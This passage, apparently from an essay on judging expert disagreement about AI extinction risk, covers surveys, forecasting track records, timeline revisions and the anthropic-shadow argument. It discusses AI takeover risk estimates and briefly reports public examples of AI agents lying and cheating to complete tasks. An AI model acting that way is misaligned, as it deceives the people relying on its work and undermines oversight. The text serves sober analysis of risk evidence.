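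Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from the safety literature, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper's abstract misreports the 21% as the share who had heard of it. The respondents least familiar with the safety ideas were also the least concerned. For example, "scalable oversight" means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew the term, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

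Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23. Squaring that shows that familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of even that may come from the safety researchers, who know the terms and reject the claim that the risks are overstated. A correlation among the academics alone would be more informative.

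The result could mean that people dismiss the risk until they learn the arguments. Concern may instead come first, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about alignment than people who think the fear is silly. A taste for abstract argument might also produce both the knowledge and the concern. Field leans towards the first explanation, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which is right. The survey also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself, so a sceptic could as easily conclude that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work.

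An experiment could test whether knowing more about alignment makes people more worried or whether worried people choose to learn more about it. A researcher would record how worried a large group of machine-learning students are, then randomly assign some of them to a long course on alignment. If those who took it ended up more worried than those who didn't, knowledge would be raising concern. The course would have to teach the sceptics' replies as thoroughly as the case for alarm, or the experiment would measure persuasion. A cheaper method is to follow students for several years without intervening. If those who later study alignment were already the most worried at the start, concern is leading people to the knowledge.

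Field ran a small experiment of this kind, randomly assigning respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. The experiment was too weak to settle much, since only 87 people reached that stage and each text took under five minutes to read. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent far longer, a median of 80 hours, and hardly changed their views. That counts against the simplest version of the first reading, though the organisers had picked these sceptics because they already held firm views.

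### Who enters the field, and who gains

Even if everyone were equally well informed, people would sort themselves into fields by opinion. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 think the risk is high. Half of those 100 move into AI safety, along with 1% of the other 900. The safety field now has 59 people, and 50 of them, or 85%, think the risk is high. Among the 941 who stayed behind, 5% do. A survey would find a large gap between specialists and non-specialists, even though the specialists knew no more than the others.

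Some people go into AI safety because they are already worried about AI. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he was very worried about extinction. Selection also affects who builds AI, since someone who thinks advanced AI will kill people has a good reason not to spend a career building it. A low median risk estimate among the people who build AI therefore needs the same discount as a high one among those who study its dangers.

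Money can distort opinion as well. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors and 5% of reports with pharmaceutical sponsors. Some of that difference may be innocent, because a company has reason to pay for studies of its most promising drugs. A reader who knows only who sponsored a favourable report should still trust it less if the sponsor was a drug company.

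Knowing only that a company leader has a financial stake in AI doesn't tell you whether to adjust their risk estimate up or down, because they could profit from either alarm or reassurance. Many people took Evan Hubinger's warning for marketing by Anthropic, whose share sale could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Such a warning can make a company's product sound powerful, and it might lead to strict rules that keep smaller rivals out. But those rules can also slow the company down, and TechSpot quotes Hinton as saying that the big companies are lobbying for less regulation.

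Others have clearer incentives. Safety researchers depend on grants and jobs that exist because people take the risk seriously. LeCun, who considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, founded the AI company AMI Labs, as Scribner notes. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a research community is more serious than an individual's financial interest, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will probably get it from the same community.

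One remedy is to listen to people without a stake. The Royal Society letter excluded anyone who had worked with the AI industry, which ruled out the mathematician Terence Tao, even though he supports the letter and published Green's post on his blog. The rule makes the letter harder to dismiss as hype, but it also excludes some of the people who have seen the technology most closely. Another remedy is to give extra weight to people who speak against their own interests. According to Fortune, Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers. Giving up a job is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people are often wrong.

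### Gowers and Hinton

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, joined the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he describes his thinking so far and makes no claim to expertise or originality.

Gowers sorts arguments into layers. The first layer contains the objections that occur to anyone who starts thinking about a subject, the second contains the standard replies, the third contains the answers to those replies, and so on. He admits that his own case against extinction risk had until recently stayed in the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. The recording never appeared, and Gowers suspects this was because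 he had offered Yudkowsky so little of interest.

He also admits that part of him had resisted looking into the question. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. This bias towards reassurance has nothing to do with money. A novice who discounts alarm from people with careers in safety should also discount reassurance from people who would find alarm inconvenient, which includes most of us.

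Layers give a novice a practical way to apply Goldman's first test. A scientist who raises an objection without knowing the standard reply should get little credit for it, however distinguished their work in another field. The test is better at exposing weak objections than at finding the truth, because a side can have an answer at every layer and still be wrong. Gowers has also taken much of his guidance from people who are already worried. They include Tsimerman, a colleague who has turned to AI safety, and Soares and Yudkowsky, whose book he read within 24 hours. A reader in his position would do well to spend a day reading the best sceptical writing too.

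Hinton already knew the technical subject, but he had to decide how far to defer to colleagues who disagreed. Journalists usually quote him as putting the risk at 10–20%. In a June 2024 question session with METR, the AI-testing organisation, he said he actually thought it was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people think it's less. He gave 10–20% as a plausible figure once he took into account "the opinions of everybody I know". Their disagreement lowered his all-things-considered estimate, but not his own impression of the risk.

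Few people who quote Hinton give both his own estimate and the one he adjusted for other people's views. *If Anyone Builds It* prints only the line about more than 50%, while Axios and Scribner give only 10–20%. The adjustment is large. If the people whose views he adjusted for averaged 1%, he would have to give his own 50% a weight of only about 29% to arrive at 15%, the midpoint of the adjusted range.

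Hinton's unadjusted 50% is the figure to pool with other experts' estimates. Averaging it with a sceptic's 0.1% gives 25%. Averaging his adjusted 15% with 0.1% gives 7.6%, but this counts the sceptics twice, because the adjustment already reflects their views. On questions where Hinton has no great advantage over his colleagues, however, such as how governments would respond, a novice would do better to follow his example of deferring to them than to adopt either number. TechSpot reports that Hinton himself calls 10–20% "just a wild guess".

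Fortune quotes Hinton making a weaker claim, that the chance of AI taking control is very likely above 1% and below 99%, and that "pretty much all the experts" can agree on this. Whether they do agree depends on who counts as an expert. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, has said 99.99%. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates well below 1%, but most of them were superforecasters, whom Hinton may not count as experts.

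### What the lack of consensus shows

Governments often wait for scientists to agree before acting. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who is concerned about existential risk, argues in *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) that scientific agreement is slow by design. Science has strict rules about which evidence counts, just as courts exclude hearsay even when it is probably true. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. Something like a consensus emerged about eighty years later, and the UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990.

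Cotra thinks the caution is worth keeping, because strict rules produce evidence so strong that people agree on it whatever they believed beforehand. The collaboration's two groups put the odds that AI will cause a catastrophe at 1 to 4 and 1 to 832. Evidence 10,000 times as probable if it will as if it won't would move both groups above 90%. No such evidence exists, so they remain far apart. Cotra also fears that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to adopt sensible rules for AI. She therefore has some sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that extinction forecasts are too unreliable for policy, though she strongly disagrees with them about the risk.

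AI changes faster than anyone can study it. METR ran a randomised trial which found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When its researchers tried to repeat the trial with tools from late 2025, the design failed because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid the risk of having to do their normal tasks without AI. Cotra thinks there is a serious chance that, with AI, scientists' caution in drawing conclusions will get people killed.

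She still hopes for a consensus strong enough to support technical standards before it is too late. Faster progress gives researchers more to study. Ten years ago people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet, and now researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying and cheating to complete tasks.

This hope is most plausible for the first two steps of the case for concern, which researchers can study in existing systems. It is weaker for the third and fourth, because nobody can run a harmless trial of a takeover. Arrhenius is also an example chosen with hindsight, so his case shows that a lone early warning can be right, but not how often such warnings are. The slow process that delayed acceptance of his warning also rightly filtered out many speculative claims.

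On their If Anyone Builds It website, Soares and Yudkowsky instead treat the disagreement as a sign that the field is immature. They argue that an immature field is usually safe, since physicists who were still arguing about the nature of matter couldn't have built a nuclear bomb. AI developers, however, can build powerful systems without understanding how they work, so disagreement among them isn't reassuring in the same way. Soares and Yudkowsky grant that this doesn't prove their book's thesis.

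Disagreement among experts seems to be weak evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Experts would disagree whether AI was dangerous or safe, as long as the reasons were hard to demonstrate in advance. The likelihood ratio is near 1, so the lack of consensus should hardly change anyone's estimate. It does show that nobody has yet found an argument, in either direction, that most informed people accept once they have heard it. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% or at 99% therefore can't justify that confidence by citing expert opinion, and has to defend each step of their reasoning.

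## Does a better short-term record show whom to trust about the risk?

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best guide to which of several rival experts to trust, and the first ones from the 2022 tournament are now available. By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the 169 participants did.

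Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The questions suited both rules because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

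The Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero. If the most accurate quarter had been much less worried than the rest, an outsider would have had a reason to side with the sceptics. But with 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be confidently distinguishable from zero, so the study could have missed a weak link in either direction. And 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, which would make any link look weaker than it is.

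### The AI questions

The two groups' records were nearly tied across all subjects but differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, and the ratio between the two probabilities.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
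| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad result, to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. That ratio of about 3.7 to 1 means that someone who had trusted the two groups equally should now be about 79% confident that the experts are the better guide to AI progress. Someone who had trusted the superforecasters three times as much, because of their proven record elsewhere, should be only about 55% confident.

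The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who expected rapid progress in 2022 would have done well on the whole set. Multiplying the four ratios, which gives 65 to 1 and a confidence above 98%, would therefore overstate the evidence, because it treats the results as independent. If a single surprise explains all four, together they count for about as much as one question, a ratio of between 2 and 4.

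The experts' lead may also come partly from enthusiasm for their own subjects. On climate technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. These were different experts from the ones who forecast AI, but if specialists generally expect their own field to move fast, they will seem to have better judgment whenever it does.

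### From exam scores to catastrophe

An Olympiad medal is evidence about only the first of the four steps in the case for concern, that AI becomes very capable.

Using the Olympiad result to decide whom to trust about extinction would go far beyond the evidence, and it would still change the estimate by less than a percentage point. Weighting the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally gives an average of 1.7%. Giving the experts 79% of the weight raises it to 2.4%.

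Correcting only the first step can change some sceptics' risk estimates even less. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. If all of their 0.12% risk estimate depended on that, becoming certain of it would raise the estimate only to 0.13%. An early arrival might worry them more, because it would leave less time to prepare. The record most weakens the argument of people who think the risk is low *because* progress will be slow, since they have now been wrong about the pace of progress.

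### The record since ChatGPT

The tournament's forecasts are from 2022, so they may be a poor guide to how the groups compare now. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared a range of forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI researchers had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

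The researchers' largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them were surveyed on when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Problem, and their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd, a LEAP panelist, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

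Todd's comparison is informal. He didn't ask the groups the same set of questions, and he chose what to include after seeing the outcomes. He had also argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the result suits him, though he reports his own misses in detail. His ordering of superforecasters and researchers matches the tournament's, which makes it more credible.

By the spring of 2026, however, the superforecasters had largely caught up. Between 20 April and 11 May, LEAP repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

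| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did and closed roughly half the gap between the two groups. On some questions they had come to expect faster progress than the experts, so being a superforecaster in 2026 does not imply expecting slow progress. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Their median date for AI that outperforms most top professionals at mental work, assuming it comes this century, was 2047, and the experts' was 2050.

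### The November revisions

METR published a report in November 2026 after three months inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

Five days later the AI Futures Project, known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) mainly forecasts when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had previously given even odds of it happening before 2029. All of the group's members now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will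 surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast. He had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

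The two revisions are not independent. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people were revising their forecasts in response to the METR report. Patel also cites the report, but he was impressed by how fast AI had advanced in mathematics as well. He argues that AI research resembles the well-defined problems at which AI already excels.

The AI Futures Project's recent record is also a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implied. For its new forecast, the group kept only the model runs that fitted METR's estimates. In one version, these gave a median date of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues discuss several explanations for the mismatch but reach no firm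 conclusion. If the model has a fault they haven't found, the runs they kept may share it.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. After publishing *AI 2027*, he pushed them back to the early 2030s for autonomous AI research and to about 2034 for superintelligence, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. Then, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its timelines had hardly changed.

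According to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, the Metaculus community's date for the first general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Consistent forecasters can't predict which way their forecasts will move next, so a steady drift is more suspicious than erratic changes. Two falls in a row don't prove much, but they are what one would expect from forecasters who react too little to each surprise.

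### Did estimates of harm rise too?

If you come to expect superintelligence sooner, your estimate of the near-term risk rises even if you think it is no more dangerous than before. Suppose you think superintelligence would have a 30% chance of taking over soon after it arrived. If you raise the chance that it arrives within a year from 5% to 33%, your estimate of the chance of a takeover in that year rises from 1.5% to about 10%.

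Paul Christiano's recent figures roughly fit this pattern. In September 2026 he spoke only of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). By November he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Dividing the takeover figure by the superintelligence figure gives about 30%. We can't tell from this whether Christiano now thinks superintelligence is more dangerous or only closer.

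The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responded to the AI Futures Project's update by saying there was "maybe" a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from living normally (quoted in Wennerberg (2026), *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). This is double the minimum in Evan Hubinger's forecast, which was 10% over ten years. But Hubinger was forecasting extinction, whereas Shlegeris included people caught up in a major war or a release of bioweapons.

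The superforecasters seemed less alarmed, although their view of AI's impact had changed more than the experts'. In the same LEAP survey, 69.8% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. Silver's scale measures the expected size of AI's impact, so a person can move up it while becoming more hopeful.

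LEAP's estimates of catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, predate the November revisions. Its forecasts for slow and rapid progress give a rough idea of how much the median expert might now change them. Shifting 30 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise the estimates to about 0.6% by 2030 and 3.2% by 2050, both still far below Christiano's figure for a single year.

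A debate later that month between Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil also separated the two questions. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needed a plan either way. They also disagreed about how well such systems would treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice, and a faster timetable can't settle that disagreement.

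### Misses in the other direction

People have been predicting AI breakthroughs too early for almost as long as there have been computers. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) begins in 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which took until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within eight years.

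More recent predictions have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected it to be writing 90% of code by then, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year. The fourth miss was Hinton's, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals would now have an even worse shortage if they had taken his advice.

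The Ledger's one correct prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. So Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic people in the debate, has a score of one out of one, while Hinton has zero out of one. Neither score is much evidence for or against their views on extinction, and none of the five settled predictions was about a catastrophe.

How we grade predictions matters as much as which ones we pick. The Ledger judged Hinton by the number of radiologists, but a grader could have separately scored his prediction that software would read scans better than they do. The Archive counts I. J. Good as wrong for saying in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" before 2000. But someone who gives events a 55% chance expects to be wrong 45% of the time, so a single failure is little evidence against a forecaster. The Ledger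 also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while Todd treats it as a small error.

Repeated claims make the count even more arbitrary. A commenter under *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that Musk said in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. If the Ledger counted these as 11 separate predictions, its success rate would fall from one in five to one in 16. If it also counted the four AI results from the 2022 tournament as successful predictions of rapid progress, the rate would rise to five in 20. The Archive includes only predictions that have failed or are still open, so its settled predictions have a success rate of zero by design.

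Even a less partisan choice of questions can determine how accurate forecasters appear. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that, on the broadest summary, they had judged the pace "just right". Yet the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were off by 28 years on a famous mathematics problem. Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 40% a year early. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in a different survey, 40% by the end of 2025, was almost exactly right.

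Separating what AI can do from what it has changed resolves some of the conflict. Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes and found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and, less clearly, overestimated economic indicators. Todd likewise says that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on growth or employment by now. But revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected.

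People who expected rapid technical progress have the better recent record on the first step in the case for concern, while those who expected institutions and workplaces to change slowly have done better on a question closer to the later steps. The second record would be more reassuring if an AI had to be widely adopted before it could do serious harm. Slow adoption would offer little protection against an AI that could do such harm from inside a few companies' data centres.

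The fairest remedy for selective scoring is to set the questions and the grading method before anyone knows the answers, as the tournament did. Its next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one if he doesn't.

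## What does survival so far prove, if extinction could never be recorded?

The organisers of the 2022 tournament can grade nearly all of its 2030 questions whichever way they turn out. The exceptions are the questions about human extinction, because nobody would be left to record that the pessimists were right. Such questions have *one-way resolution*, meaning that people can publicly confirm only one of the two answers. Failed extinction forecasts can therefore accumulate, but no successful one will ever be recorded, even if the danger is real. How much the failures show depends on exactly what the forecaster predicted.

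### Four kinds of claim

The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that some claims are easy to refute and impossible to prove, while others are the reverse. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can prove it. One black swan also proves "there is a black swan somewhere", which no failed search can rule out. Warnings about AI differ in a similar way, but some of the events that would confirm a warning would also kill the people observing them.

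| Claim | Could anyone record that it was true? | Could anyone record that it was false? |
|---|---|---|
| AI will kill everyone by 2100 | No | Yes, in 2100 |
| AI will cause a global catastrophe some day | Yes, once it happens | No, because there is always more time |
| If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies | No | Yes, but only after someone builds it |
| AI will cause a catastrophe unless people take precautions | Yes, if they take none and it happens | Only if they take none and it doesn't happen |

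A sceptic can never disprove a claim that something will happen "some day". Each decade in which it doesn't happen makes the claim a little less plausible, but the person who made it can always ask for another decade. If the claim is that AI will some day kill *everyone*, nobody could confirm it either, because no one would be left to do so.

"If anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, has the form of a scientific law. It would be refuted if a single group of people built superintelligence and lived. Popper admired theories that could be refuted in this way, but nobody has built superintelligence yet, so human survival up to the end of 2026 is no evidence against the claim.

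Popper's point is about claims that are simply true or false. Most forecasters in this dispute give probabilities. No outcome strictly refutes a forecast of 20%, but an outcome can still be evidence for one forecaster over another.

### If 2100 arrives safely

By the end of the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The concerned group therefore gave an 80% chance of avoiding one, and the sceptics 99.88%. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio will favour the sceptics by about 1.25 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then be only 56% confident in the sceptics.

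If the catastrophe happens, the ratio is 20 / 0.12, or about 167 to 1 in favor of the concerned group, and the same person should become more than 99% confident in that group. People living under a permanent machine takeover could still make that calculation, but nobody could after an extinction.

Survival is weak evidence against the concerned group because they expected it too. Someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance by 2100 gives survival an 80% chance, so pointing out in 2100 that humanity is still alive would be a poor rebuttal.

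Forecasters who are nearly certain of catastrophe have much more to lose.

| Credence in catastrophe by a given date | Ratio in the sceptics' favour if the date passes safely |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 20% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 10 to 1 |
| 99.99% | about 10,000 to 1 |

If someone forecasts a 90% risk by a certain date and the date passes safely, the evidence also favours the concerned group's forecast over theirs, by 8 to 1. If they then forecast 90% for a later date and that passes too, the combined evidence favours the sceptics' forecast over theirs by about 100 to 1. Survival therefore tests confident forecasts with deadlines but hardly tests moderate ones. Even that weak test is not yet complete, since Hubinger's forecast runs to 2036, Carlsmith's to 2070 and the collaboration's to 2100.

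### Danger that has not begun

Safe years can count against a forecast even before its deadline, depending on when the forecaster expected the danger to come. Suppose that in 2023, the year of the collaboration, three people all gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 but expected the danger at different times. If the world reaches 2050 safely, that will count against some of their forecasts much more than others.

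| When they expected the danger | Ratio in the sceptics' favour in 2050 | Risk they should still expect by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely before 2050 | 1.25 to 1 | 0% |
| Evenly across the whole period | 1.08 to 1 | 13.5% |
| Entirely after 2050 | 1 to 1 | 20% |

For someone who expected the risk to be spread evenly over time, surviving the three years from 2023 to 2026 shifts the odds towards the sceptics by a factor of only about 1.009. Many people who are worried about AI would not accept even that shift, because they expect the danger to come with a capability that AI does not have yet.

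Paul Christiano's November forecast shows how to score a prediction like this. He gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and about a 30% chance of a takeover if it arrives. Suppose nobody slows down and the year ends without superintelligence. Anyone who was sure it would not arrive then scores better than Christiano, having given that outcome 1.5 times the probability he did, but no one has learned whether superintelligence would be dangerous. If it does arrive and no takeover follows, anyone who was sure it would be safe scores better on that question, having given safety, given its arrival, about 1.4 times the probability he did.

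This reasoning can also protect a bad theory. If the dangerous system is always the next one, no released system will count against the forecast.

### The anthropic shadow

Some scholars doubt that survival is ordinary evidence. Anyone looking back on history must have survived it, so people would see a record of survival however dangerous the world was. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that this leads us to underestimate natural disasters (Ćirković, 2007). He and two colleagues later named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010).

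Suppose a supervolcano erupts in a given period with probability *P*, and humanity survives an eruption with probability *Q*. There is a 1 − *P* chance of no eruption and a *PQ* chance of an eruption with survivors. In all other cases there is nobody left to study geology. The chance that survivors will find an eruption in their past is therefore

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

and the true probability is higher than this by a factor of

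(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

Ćirković's example is an eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a million years and a 10% chance (*Q*) of leaving survivors if it does. The first formula gives 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%, so the true probability is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their history. As *Q* approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They argue likewise that the lack of recent craters from 100-kilometre asteroids does not show that such impacts are rare.

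The argument was developed for natural hazards. If it also applied to AI, survival to 2100 would not favour either group, because anyone alive then was bound to observe survival whichever group was right. The likelihood ratio would be 1 to 1 instead of 1.25 to 1, which would make little difference to the sceptics. But the forecaster who put the risk at 90% would escape the 10-to-1 penalty, and a cult leader who had announced the end of the world every year for fifty years would escape any penalty too. The argument probably contains a mistake, since it would excuse every failed prediction of extinction.

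The philosopher Teruji Thomas tries to find it in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024). He starts with a simple example and changes one detail at a time. Jacob flips a coin of unknown bias many times, gets heads on a tenth of the flips, and concludes that the chance of heads is about a tenth. Thomas then adds a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads, and supposes that it never barked. Its silence is evidence that there were few heads. But Jacob has already counted the heads, so he learns nothing more about the coin from the silence.

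In the next version of the example, eruptions replace heads, and eruptions that end all life replace barks. Jill, a Martian, studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. She finds eruptions in a tenth of the periods, none of which ended all life. Like Jacob, she should conclude that the eruption rate is about a tenth per period.

Jack lives on Earth and has read the same history as Jill, so they know the same facts about eruptions. Unlike Jill, he could never have observed a fatal eruption. But the only relevant thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, which is no more likely at one eruption rate than at another, so he should agree with her. In Thomas's view, a person's beliefs should depend on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they couldn't easily have had different evidence.

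The factor of 5.5 compares the true rate of eruptions with the rate survivors typically see. If eruptions come in half of all periods and each has a 10% chance of leaving survivors, survivors will typically see an eruption in about one period in 11. That doesn't mean survivors who see one eruption in 11 periods should infer a true rate of one half, because a world that dangerous would almost certainly have no survivors after 11 periods.

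| Evidence | Chance if the rate is 1 in 2 | Chance if the rate is 1 in 11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Lower rate, by 280 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 9.9% | Higher rate, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | Lower rate, by 72 to 1 |

Supporters of the anthropic shadow focus on the second row and overlook the first. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, the mistake people make when they trust a medical test without asking how likely the disease was before the test.

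The most disputable step is the one from Jacob to Jill, as Thomas acknowledges. Unlike Jacob's coin, eruptions affect how many people ever exist, and some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world treat the number of observers as relevant. In a comment on Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about the paper, Trammell applied the two main theories to a simple case in which someone thinks the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, and then survives a year. Under both theories, the chance that the risk is 50% falls from one half to 5/14, about 36%, just as it would under Bayes' rule for any other event.

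Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that the theories give slightly different figures if there are two planets, about 36% and 38.5%. A full anthropic shadow would leave the figure at 50%, and Trammell doubts that anyone defends a theory with that result.

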